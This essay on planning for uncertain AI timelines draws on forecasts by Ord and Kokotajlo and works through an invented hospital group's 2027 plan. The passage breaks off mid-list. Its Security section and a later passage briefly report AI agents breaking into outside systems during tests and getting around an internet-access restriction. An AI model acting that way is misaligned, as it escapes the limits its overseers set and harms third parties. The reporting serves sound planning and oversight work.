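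Some of this work is only worth doing if it starts early. An older paper by Ord discusses "serial depth", meaning work in which each step depends on the one before, so adding people later cannot make up for lost years. He recommended putting more effort over the following decade into growth and choosing a direction. That decade is over, so a new field started today has less time to grow.

### Hedging against early arrival and betting on it

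Ord distinguishes hedging against early AI from betting on it. Planners hedge when they put somewhat more resources into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because society will be least prepared if AI comes soon. They bet when they commit so much that they will be in trouble if AI comes late.

A foundation that accepts Kokotajlo's figures puts the chance of arrival before January 2029 at 28%. It can hedge by spending 40% of its budget on projects for that case. If it instead spends 95% and closes its programme for students, it is betting on early arrival, with a 72% chance of reaching January 2029 with little money left and nobody trained to carry on.

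Organisations can also bet on late arrival, often without noticing. The hospital group would be making this bet if it signed its five-year records contract with no way to end it early and no plan for what AI might do in the meantime. Even on Ord's relatively late dates, the board would be ignoring about a one in five chance of early arrival.

If transformative AI arrives late, organisations will have more time to prepare, but the rest of the world will have changed too. Ord expects that if it came in 2028, the United States would probably have the same president, and the leading companies and technologies would be familiar. By 2035, a burst investment bubble might have removed today's leading developers, and export controls might have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. Unemployment might be above 10%, which would change what voters want governments to do about AI.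 The technology could also be different, since the chatbots of 2026 rest on a design that did not exist nine years before he wrote.

Ord concludes that people planning for AI to arrive late should rely less on the details of today's world and be more open to ideas that would fail now. They should also avoid compromising their values to please whoever currently runs companies and governments. They should protect their reputation too, because people who warn loudly about 2027 may be ignored in 2035 if that date proves wrong. Most of this matters less to a hospital group, but it could reasonably avoid building its systems so tightly around one AI supplier that it couldn't switch.

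### The case for concentrating on early arrival

Some people accept Ord's wide distribution but still think most effort should go to early dates, including the reader who found that deference changed little. He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He expects early arrival to be more dangerous and more neglected, and thinks it is easier to plan for because the world would still resemble the present. He also believes that work designed for early arrival will usually remain useful if AI comes late, and that the reverse is less often true.

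Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that someone who thinks AI will probably go well may also think that most of the remaining danger comes from AI arriving unusually early, before anyone is ready. Someone with that view who wants to prevent a catastrophe would prepare for dates earlier than the most likely ones. Delaney also notes that people who prepare for early arrival can change their plans if AI turns out to be slow, but those who prepare for late arrival may not have time to adjust.

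After listing the arguments on both sides, Delaney leans towards acting on the 30th percentile, the date by which a planner thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date falls in early 2029 on Kokotajlo's distribution and between 2031 and 2038 on Ord's, probably in the first half of that range. A planner who applies Delaney's rule to Ord's probabilities would therefore prepare for a later date than Kokotajlo's median.

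The claim that early work transfers well is plausible for much research. A team that studies how to monitor AI systems, in preparation for a crisis in 2028, will still have its skills in 2035. The claim is less convincing for political strategy, where a public warning tied to a year can damage the people who made it. Another reader was more concerned that Anthropic and others justify advancing AI by saying that it is coming soon anyway and that responsible people should build it. If early dates encourage that reasoning, acting on them could do harm even if AI develops slowly.

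The best-developed challenge to favouring early dates is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor. They set aside how likely each date is and compare an action's leverage, meaning how much good it would do, if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work to prevent AI from taking control from people, leverage depends on both how much the work reduces the chance of a takeover and how good the future would be without one. People who favour early dates often consider only the first factor.

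They estimate that a future without a takeover would be about 30% to 50% more valuable if AI research were automated in 2035 rather than 2027. The main reason is that very fast progress in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. A future without a takeover would be less valuable if automation came in 2045 than in 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then.

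These figures are fragile. Taylor's estimates for 2027 and 2035 are four to five times as high as MacAskill's, although the ratios between dates are similar. They describe several inputs as guesses and say that 2027 might have come out ahead if they had made their estimates on another day. Their advice on who should focus on which date is more useful. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well do the most good by preparing for early arrival. Funders would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027, and may have more effect if they plan for about 2035, when they might also be able to pay for AI systems to do safety research. For work on making the future better once people have avoided an AI takeover, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively suggest dates around 2045.

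Leverage still has to be weighted by the probability of each date. If a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover twice as much in the 2027 case, but the future would be 1.5 times as valuable in the 2035 case, then she has about 1.3 times as much leverage in the 2027 case. If she also thinks 2035 is twice as likely, preparing for 2035 has the higher expected value. Concentrating on early arrival makes sense only for people whose extra leverage in that case is large enough to make up for its lower probability, or who, like Ord's critic, don't think the probability is low.

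### Does anyone hedge too much?

Ord believes that governments, academics and civil society do too little to hedge against advanced AI arriving early. He thinks people who work on AI safety already hedge strongly against it, may have begun to bet on it, and probably undervalue projects that need five years or more.

The first half of his view is easier to defend. Any organisation whose five-year plan ignores AI is unprepared for an event that even Ord considers about 20% likely within that time, and a modest hedge can be worthwhile at much lower odds. He does not measure how many plans ignore AI.

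His evidence about the safety community is thin. He has seen many more appeals for work aimed at early arrival than for work aimed at late arrival, but he says he doesn't know how the community actually divides its effort. One reader replied that researchers on problems other than alignment almost never ask how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon. The reader also thought a serious hedge would include much more work on slowing AI down. If the reader is right, a good deal of the community's work will help only if AI arrives late, even though the community talks about early arrival.

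Spending figures, although old, also suggest that funders were not betting on early arrival. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) estimated that funders concerned with AI risk were spending at most 3% of their capital each year. Its model extends the formula above. For each possible date, it multiplies the probability that AGI arrives by the chance that it goes well, which depends on how much funders have spent on research and influence by then. The best spending rate for the 2020s ranged from about 5% a year, if the median date was 2050, to about 35%, if it was 2030, with safety assumed to be hard in both cases.

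The exact rates are not very reliable. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5% a year even if AGI comes soon, and says that its own model is wrong. A community could also spend little and still bet on short timelines, by saving most of its money and choosing only projects that produce results by 2028.

Cook and Corlouer also tested the opposite bet. Some people expect AI soon but think so little can be done in time that they should prepare for late arrival instead. In the model, this was only occasionally the best choice, and only when the current odds of success were poor, a few decades of preparation would bring large gains, and there was little risk that some other disaster would make the preparation useless.

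Delaney suggests that someone should analyse how the safety community divides its effort between early and late dates. He thinks staff at AI developers and in key government posts should concentrate on very early dates, and school pupils on later ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. A funder can check its own grants without waiting for that analysis. It can write down when each project should produce results, then add up how much of its funding would have produced results by the time AI arrived, if that were 2028, 2035 or 2045.

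## Preparing for present AI and preparing for rapid progress compared

A foundation can prepare for AI mainly by changing when it makes grants. The hospital group also has to keep treating patients, and many of its board's December decisions concern AI that staff and attackers can already use. Other items are worth paying for only if AI improves quickly, and the board should identify them before it debates forecasts.

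### Robust and timeline-contingent measures

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues sort measures by how much their value depends on when transformative AI arrives. A robust measure is worthwhile whether it arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a technique not yet invented. For a government, they suggest hiring people who understand the technology, learning to evaluate AI systems and tracking their capabilities. A timeline-contingent measure is worthwhile under only one assumption about the speed of progress. Examples are imposing strict safety rules immediately, which makes sense if transformative AI will arrive soon, and taking a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which makes sense if it won't.

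Preparation for present AI is nearly always robust, because the systems already exist. Some preparation for rapid progress is robust too. For example, a right to leave the records contract early would help if a much better product appeared in 2028 or if the supplier went bankrupt. Closing the medical secretaries' training course, however, would be a bet on rapid progress, because the group would run short of secretaries if progress slowed.

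Sarma and colleagues also set out what evidence should prompt each kind of measure. Security measures should respond to demonstrated capability, because an AI system that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. Practical obstacles may still stop attackers from using a new capability, so planners have to ask whether it changes the balance between attack and defence. Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, since building a testing laboratory too early does much less harm than being caught unprepared.

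Support for innovation should continue whatever the forecasts, because research programmes and skilled workforces take years to build. Governments can wait for observed effects on jobs, wages and productivity before they start economic adjustment measures, but they have to prepare those measures beforehand. Retraining places, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and funding for unemployment insurance can take years of legislative and administrative work.

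The advice on innovation is the hardest to apply outside national policy. It rests partly on keeping the United States ahead of its competitors, and people who think faster AI development is itself the danger would not call it robust. The smaller lesson for a hospital group is to train staff and keep its data in order every year. The advice on jobs assumes that disruption takes years. Sarma and colleagues accept that ordinary retraining might not be enough if AI automated much office work at once.

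### How much organisations use AI now

The US Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. In November 2025 it widened its main question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used "in any business function", so earlier figures are not comparable. The bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that, on the new question, 18% of firms were using AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The share was 19.8% in early May and about 22% by July.

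Larger employers use AI more. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. Even among firms that have adopted AI, 57% use it in three or fewer functions, such as sales.

Surveys of workers give higher numbers. According to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), Gallup found that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, but only 47% said their organisation had adopted it. Some people are probably using AI that their employer has not provided, and the hospital board should assume that some of its own staff are too.

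The financial results are much less impressive. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a May and June McKinsey survey of 1,719 people at organisations around the world. Among organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents beyond pilot projects, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and the answers are managers' own judgements, so the lack of change is more informative than the 37% figure.

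A survey of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia found even less effect. Executives at 89% of them reported that AI had not changed their productivity over the three years to 2025, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese account of the study. Most of that period came before the strongest coding agents were released.

Firms predict their own adoption of AI fairly well. At the turn of the year, 22% expected to be using it within six months, and about that share were. They are worse at predicting its effect on staffing. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. This year 39% expect cuts. If they overestimate by the same proportion, about 17% will report them, though faster AI progress could make last year's error a poor guide.

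### Why capability can rise faster than results

The best evidence on how far AI use translates into results comes from software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but finished only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, total use of newly launched apps did not rise.

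Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a "weak-link" model, in which people who have to review and finish the work limit what AI can add. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. Elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another, and 0.25 is low. If both inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption to keep the example simple, the output Y of one stage is:

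Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the AI-produced work that reaches the stage, and H is the human effort available to check and complete it. If both start at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises output by 26%, and further increases in A add almost nothing. Output cannot double until H has risen by about 59%, however large A is.

Hospitals have similar limits. AI might draft a discharge letter in seconds, but a doctor still has to read it, and the patient cannot leave until the pharmacy has supplied the medicines. If AI became good enough to do the checking, results could improve suddenly after years of small gains. Flat profits in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that later systems will have little effect.

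One company has already handed much of its checking to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to double the number of pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review) each engineer completed. The company reached the target after ten months, with output per developer at 2.09 times its earlier level and total volume at 3.1 times. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each had about twice as much to review.

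The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse or repair changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But those measures miss many defects, and He and colleagues could not tell how much the extra code was worth.

It is also unclear how much of the increase AI caused. The main estimate is that AI made each developer 46% more productive on this measure, but two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also treat the company as a favourable case, because it did not limit staff use of AI tools.

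### Staffing and training

Many employers still need to teach the basics of AI and set rules for its use. Tran (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reports for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis that the greatest need may be simple training for businesses that are still experimenting. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through its training programme, 74% of those using AI had no formal policy on employees' use of it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The hospital group's staff need to know which patient details they may enter into a chatbot and who is responsible for errors in the letters it drafts.

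The New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics found that most businesses train people to do their present jobs better. If progress is rapid, some of those jobs may shrink before the plan ends in 2031. The board could prepare by approving training places for medical secretaries one year at a time and helping them move into other hospital work. It should be slower to cut radiography places, because radiographers take years to train and so the group could not quickly replace them.

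Teaching secretaries to check AI-drafted letters is useful whether or not AI progresses rapidly. It reduces errors now and builds a skill that will still matter if AI does most of the drafting. Starting early also helps because people take time to learn the tools. In a study by He and colleagues, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and doubled only after about nine months. Heavy users may have been more productive for other reasons, but an organisation that waits for better AI should not expect to catch up in a few weeks.

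### Security

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests that should have kept the agents away from real targets. In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access.

These incidents involved some of the most capable models, in settings designed to test or train them, so they are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would do the same. They do show that the capability exists, which is the condition Sarma and colleagues set for acting on security. A hospital could also be a victim without having bought any AI.

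The group therefore already needs to limit what each agent can access, record what it does and fix known software flaws promptly. Xavier (2026, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*) recommends several layers of protection because any one safeguard may fail. For example, an agent that books appointments should have its own account with no access to prescriptions, so that a mistake or malicious instruction does limited damage.

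Rapid progress would leave less time to respond. If attackers could find and exploit flaws within hours, a monthly update would be too slow, and the group would need staff who could isolate a ward's computers at night. It might also have to replace scanners years before they wear out because they no longer receive security updates. Replacing them all in 2027 would be expensive and hard to justify if progress slowed. Listing every connected device and separating the oldest from the rest of the network would help against today's attackers and show the board what to replace first.

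### Procurement and contracts

AI products can fall out of use faster than hospitals buy software. The hospital group's records contract would run for five years. The company in He and colleagues' study began recording its developers' use of the coding tool Cursor in February 2025, and had dropped the tool a year later. By then most of the developers were using Claude Code, which had arrived around the middle of 2025.

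In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build it with AI coding tools. Health care was among the sectors where this was most common, although only 47 respondents worked in it. A hospital has to maintain any software it builds, so building is a better option for a rota planner than for patient records. AI may also help less with old systems. Adopting it raised developers' output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from no effect.

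For present AI, a contract should specify who can see patient data, who pays for errors and how much warning the supplier must give before changing the model behind a feature. Rapid progress makes the right to leave early more valuable. Suppose a five-year contract for the records software costs £2 million a year, and the supplier wants another £100,000 a year for the right to leave after two years. If better products appeared, staying for the last three years might cost the group £3 million more than leaving. On these invented figures, the right is worth buying if the board sees at least a 15% chance of using it. The group should also insist on being able to export its records in a form that another system can read, since it will need this whenever the contract ends.

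### Decisions handed to AI agents

Xavier suggests classifying each use of AI by the kind of risk, the sensitivity of the work and whether an error can be undone. An agent could then move a routine appointment on its own, because staff can move it back. It could draft a letter about a cancer diagnosis, but a clinician would have to approve it before anyone sent it. The hospitals need these limits now because present systems are too unreliable in unfamiliar situations to work without them.

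A rule that a person must approve everything can fail even if everyone follows it. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while people approved about half without comment throughout. Suppose a hospital consultant has an hour a day to check 30 letters, or two minutes each. If AI triples the number of letters, she will have 40 seconds each unless the hospital gives her more time.

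Some software teams have stopped trying to review code themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction from the company StrongDM to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others believe people must remain accountable at every step. A hospital has less room to experiment than a software company, because a team can often reverse a bad code change but a patient may not recover from a missed referral.

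More capable agents would produce more work and take on longer tasks, so people would see less of how the work was done. The group would then need independent checks on a random sample of completed cases and a way to halt an agent partway through a task. It can prepare by keeping a list of the decisions agents may make and limiting the agents' workload to what staff can properly check. When AI improves, the board can extend the list one decision at a time.

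### Finance

AI tools can become expensive as people find more uses for them. Spending on Claude Code at He and colleagues' company rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Output meanwhile rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, so the AI cost per pull request went up more than tenfold. For 100 people, the same rise in spending would take the annual bill from about $50,000 to just over $1 million. Most hospital staff would use far less than a programmer, but agents that run all day could change that.

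In the McKinsey survey, one in five respondents said their organisation was limiting AI use because of running costs. A finance director can set monthly limits today and should compare spending with finished work, such as letters sent without correction. Drafts are a poor measure because AI can produce any number of them.

The group should also avoid spending savings before it has made them. If its five-year budget assumes that AI will remove 100 posts by 2029, slow progress will leave it with a deficit. To prepare for rapid progress, the group needs a reserve that the board can release within weeks to pay for urgent security work or a better system. The group might need this money just as its costs are rising, so relying on savings from AI to fund the reserve would be risky.

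### When an AI service fails or disappears

A hospital may lose an AI service for an afternoon or permanently. The temporary US order against foreign users of two Anthropic models shows that a customer can lose access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Every department that relies on AI should already have a written plan for working without it.

Staff also need practice working without AI, because research cited by He and colleagues suggests that long reliance on it can erode the skills people need to check its work. The hospitals could run a clinic without AI for one day every three months and record which tasks staff can no longer finish in time.

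Rapid progress would increase the damage from an AI failure, because more work would depend on AI and fewer employees would remember the old method. Interruptions might also become more common if developers or governments restricted the most powerful systems. A second supplier is useful only if its product runs on a different model. For urgent work such as reading emergency scans, the group should keep enough trained people to continue without any AI, even if their salaries make the service look inefficient when the AI is working.

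### How the mix differs between organisations

An ordinary firm can put most of its effort into present AI. It has customers to serve this year, and it can change many of its plans within months. It can prepare for rapid progress mainly by avoiding commitments it could not get out of, such as a long office lease for staff it may not need. A firm that sells routine written work, such as translation, has more reason to prepare for rapid progress, because AI could replace its product as well as change how it operates.

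Public bodies have less freedom. Xavier argues that they cannot pass their responsibility to a supplier, and that their rules should remain usable if AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or speeds up. He recommends reviewing those rules every three or six months, including any dependence on particular suppliers. He built this framework from existing reports and has not tested it. Governments must also create the systems to support people if jobs disappear. An employment ministry may therefore need to spend more on preparing for rapid progress than a firm of the same size, even though it has seen few job losses so far.

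AI developers need to do security and safety work earlier than their customers, because their staff use new models months before anyone else can buy them. The incidents in 2026 began inside developers' own tests, so waiting for a product launch would have been too late. Sarma and colleagues consider safety research and the ability to evaluate models to be robust investments for developers. They also want developers to measure how much of their research AI is doing, but recognise that each may hesitate to publish the results while its rivals keep theirs private.

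A funder has few operations to protect and can pay for work that others neglect. Firms already have a commercial reason to train their staff, so a grant for that may add little. Sarma and colleagues suggest that research funders support better forecasting and measurement of AI capability, which are useful however fast AI progresses. A funder might also pay a hospital to test how well it copes without AI and publish the results, since other hospitals would benefit but no single hospital has much reason to cover the cost.

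### An illustrative plan for a hospital group

This plan is for an imaginary group with three hospitals and 4,000 staff, and all its figures are invented. The chief operating officer is responsible for the plan, which the board approves in December 2026 alongside the five-year workforce and computer plan.

| Function | Start by March 2027 for present AI | Prepare in 2027 for rapid progress | Do not do yet |
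|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing and training | Give all staff two hours of basic training; teach secretaries to check AI drafts | Approve secretaries' training places yearly; agree routes into other jobs | Cut posts before workload has fallen |
| Security | List all AI agents and connected devices; restrict each agent's access | Arrange night cover; practise isolating a hospital's network | Replace every old scanner at once |
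| Contracts | Require notice of model changes and a usable export of records | Buy the right to leave the records contract after two years | Build a new patient-records system in-house |
| Decisions by agents | Let agents move routine appointments; require a clinician to approve medical letters | Set up random checks of completed cases | Let agents change treatment |
| Finance | Set monthly limits; report the cost of each completed letter | Hold a £300,000 reserve | Budget for savings nobody has observed |
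| Continuity | Write manual procedures for every department that uses AI | Run one clinic without AI each quarter; test a second supplier | Give up the staff needed to read emergency scans without AI |

Of the £1.5 million budget for 2027, £900,000 is for present AI, most of it for training and security. Another £300,000 is for preparing for rapid progress, including £100,000 for the right to leave the records contract, and the remaining £300,000 is the reserve. Radiography training continues at its present level. In June 2027 the chief operating officer will report on which measures are working, how much staff time the checks take and whether any item in the last column should move.

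## The costs of preparing too early and too late

The hospital group's plan for 2027 puts £300,000, a fifth of its budget, into preparing for rapid AI progress. Some of that money will be wasted if AI improves slowly, but the board may wish it had spent far more if AI improves quickly. People working on AI policy often argue that preparing too late is so much worse than preparing too early that planners should lean towards starting early.

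### The asymmetry argument

Sarma and colleagues illustrate the argument with two failures. In the first, transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready. Companies release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, AI fails in high-stakes work, regulation is chaotic, and the country loses ground to rivals with a clearer strategy. In the second, transformative AI arrives in 2050, but the country began preparing in the 2020s. It pays early for testing laboratories, technical staff and monitoring, but can use them all in the meantime.

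This comparison sets the worst result of neglect against a mild form of preparation. Opening a testing laboratory ten years early wastes some money, but banning a whole class of AI models ten years early also stops people from using them, which might do as much harm as the danger the ban was meant to prevent. Planners therefore have to make the argument separately for each measure. Sarma and colleagues accept the argument when it is applied to security and better forecasting, and otherwise report it alongside the case against it.

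A simple condition shows what the argument needs. A measure is worth taking if:

p × e × L > c

Here p is the probability that AI arrives early, L is the loss if it does and nobody has prepared, e is the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and c is what the measure costs.

Suppose the hospital group could spend £500,000 to keep a separate copy of its patient records for the five years to the end of 2031, out of reach of anyone who broke into the main network. If AI arrives early and the group has no copy, its expected loss from attacks is £4 million, for example from a one in five chance of an attack costing £20 million. These figures are invented, but the table's probabilities of AI arriving within about five years come from Ord and Kokotajlo.

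| Probability of early arrival | Expected saving if the copy prevents 75% of the loss | Expected saving if it prevents 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | £600,000 | £160,000 |
| 50% (Kokotajlo) | £1,500,000 | £400,000 |

The choice between Ord's and Kokotajlo's forecasts matters only if the copy would prevent between 25% and 62.5% of the loss. If it prevents 75%, it is worth £500,000 on either forecast, and if it prevents only 20%, perhaps because attackers would get into the copy too, it isn't worth that on either. The board may therefore need an engineer's estimate of how well the copy would work more than a debate about AI timelines.

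The cost should be net of any benefits the measure brings if AI arrives late. If the copy also saved £300,000 during ordinary computer failures, its net cost would be £200,000, and at 75% effectiveness it would be worth buying at any probability above about 7%. Robust measures are much easier to justify for this reason. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a similar point about countries and companies. He argues that if AI accidents keep happening, the well prepared could end up ahead of those who won the race to develop AI. He supports this with a theory of industrial accidents and a set of scenarios, but nobody has yet observed it.

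The inputs also affect one another. A very near date probably makes L larger, but it lowers e for any measure that takes years to build. Sarma and colleagues admit that under the shortest timelines, most of the research they recommend won't matter.

### What early preparation can cost

Critics of the asymmetry argument think its supporters overlook most of the harm from preparing too early. Money that the hospital group spends on a speculative danger can't shorten this year's waiting lists. Governments can do more damage, because their rules apply to everyone else. A large AI company can afford a compliance department and a start-up often can't, so premature regulation may protect the companies it was supposed to restrain. Rules that make it hard to release open models, which anyone can download and run, would leave power with a few developers. Restrictions on what AI may do with security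 flaws could stop a hospital's own staff from finding them, while attackers used models without those restrictions.

These costs are hard to see because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues point out that such losses are diffuse and delayed, whereas after a catastrophe everyone can identify who failed to prepare. Officials who worry about blame will therefore tend to regulate too much.

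Critics also argue that anyone can justify any spending by making L large enough. If a disaster would cost £10 trillion, a measure with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it is worth £10 million. A lobbyist could repeat the calculation for a hundred measures, and nobody could show that the one-in-a-million estimates were wrong.

Planners can't solve this problem by ignoring very large losses, since some of them may be real. They can ask for evidence about e, as the board should with its records copy, and refuse to fund a measure when nobody can explain how it would reduce the loss. They should also check whether a measure might itself cause a disaster. A licensing scheme that left advanced AI with three companies might make a terrorist attack less likely but a seizure of power more likely. In that case e could be negative, and a larger L would increase the expected harm.

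### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. Although they call AI "normal", they expect it to transform the economy over several decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

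One account of how AI affects society separates four steps that others often merge. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and organisations and laws then adapt. The speed of each step is limited, so a sudden jump in what AI can do needn't cause a sudden jump in its effects.

The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict which patients would develop sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Mistakes like this are hard to find before a system is used on real patients, which is why hospitals, courts and insurers often rely on much older statistical methods.

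Learning by trial and error is also slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. An AI system can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because companies could expand their road tests only as fast as safety allowed. People can have access to a tool without depending on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

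Narayanan and Kapoor think that nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, would make matters worse. Examples include licences to build advanced models and bans on open ones. Many organisations already know how to train capable models, and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. If nonproliferation succeeded, thousands of products would depend on the same few models and share their flaws. An attack could then spread widely, as computer worms did among Windows machines in the 2000s. If a model were stolen or leaked, nobody would have built other defences.

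*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, considers an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens those who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Its main precedent is encryption. The US government feared that criminals would use encryption software, so it restricted exports and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on the technology.

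Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, or society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would help whether an attacker used a stolen model, an open one or no AI at all. Planners don't have to forecast which model will be dangerous, or when. But resilience requires legislators, agencies and thousands of organisations to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at this kind of work, which seriously weakens their case.

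### How the argument stands after 2026

The economic half of the argument has held up well. The McKinsey survey and Demirer and colleagues' study of software developers found that results lagged well behind the use of AI. The writer Derek Thompson observed in May 2026 that jobs and wages for radiologists were still growing, even though the occupation had recently seemed vulnerable. But people who expect a sudden change later would also predict slow results now, so slow results so far don't show which view is right.

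Narayanan and Kapoor's position looks less secure on AI research. In September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they described the field as "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. Fourteen months later, METR estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which it attributed mostly to AI. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and could not assume that safety work would keep pace.

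A twofold speed-up at one company is far short of AI that develops its own successors. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August. The evidence on whether AI can do open-ended research is mixed and too limited to settle the question. In one experiment that the institute describes, Anthropic's models improved results on an unsolved AI safety problem by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with similar time. *At a glance*, a list of essays by Narayanan and Kapoor, includes one from August 2026 that concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do such research.

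The security incidents of 2026 are harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. In their guide, they hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not while developers build it. But the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July were unreleased models. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running agents on a company's own network counts as deployment, and that ordinary engineering, such as tighter limits on access, would have contained the agents. Both replies are reasonable, but they also mean that governments can't rely on the long gap between a working system and a widely used product.

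One of their predictions will be difficult to check. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They don't count tests in which people give up £20 to charity, since people often donate willingly, so a study in which AI raised more money than human fundraisers would not count against the prediction.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and that their whole argument would then probably be wrong. They also say that a reader can consistently accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument. A hospital board could do that, since the two wrote in 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology.

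### When it pays to wait

People who expect slow diffusion often conclude that there is time to wait and learn more. Waiting does have a value, and the records copy shows where it comes from. Suppose the board could put off its decision until December 2027 and would know by then whether AI was going to arrive early. It would pay for the copy only if it turned out to need one. But some attacks might come before the copy was ready, so only a share k of the protection would survive the delay. The two choices are worth:

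Buy now: p × e × L − c

Wait a year: p × (k × e × L − c)

If the copy prevents 75% of the loss, buying now is worth £100,000 using Ord's probability, and waiting is better if at least a third of the protection survives the delay. Using Kokotajlo's probability, buying now is worth £1 million, and waiting is better only if more than 83% survives. Two board members could therefore agree that the copy is worth buying but disagree about whether to buy it this year.

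This example overstates the benefit of waiting, because no real signal is certain. If the board learned nothing new during a year's delay, it would lose a year's protection for no benefit. Waiting helps only when useful evidence arrives while there is still time to act on it.

Evidence about the speed of AI research may not become available by default. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, finds that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Even the public version of METR's review of Anthropic has much of its evidence redacted.

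Waiting sometimes improves the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that early regulation can lock in categories that later make no sense. For instance, a law might label all AI in insurance "high-risk", even though one system decides claims and another only turns scanned pages into text. Waiting a year may produce a much better rule.

An organisation can often pay to make waiting safer. The hospital group might spend £20,000 now on designing the copy and agreeing a price with a supplier. If that cut the installation time from nine months to three, the board could wait for better evidence while giving up less protection.

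### An attempt at low-regret policy

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, assessed the request for the Institute for Progress. They concluded that the risks were uncertain but serious enough to justify some preparation, and proposed five criteria for choosing it. A measure should:

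1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely;
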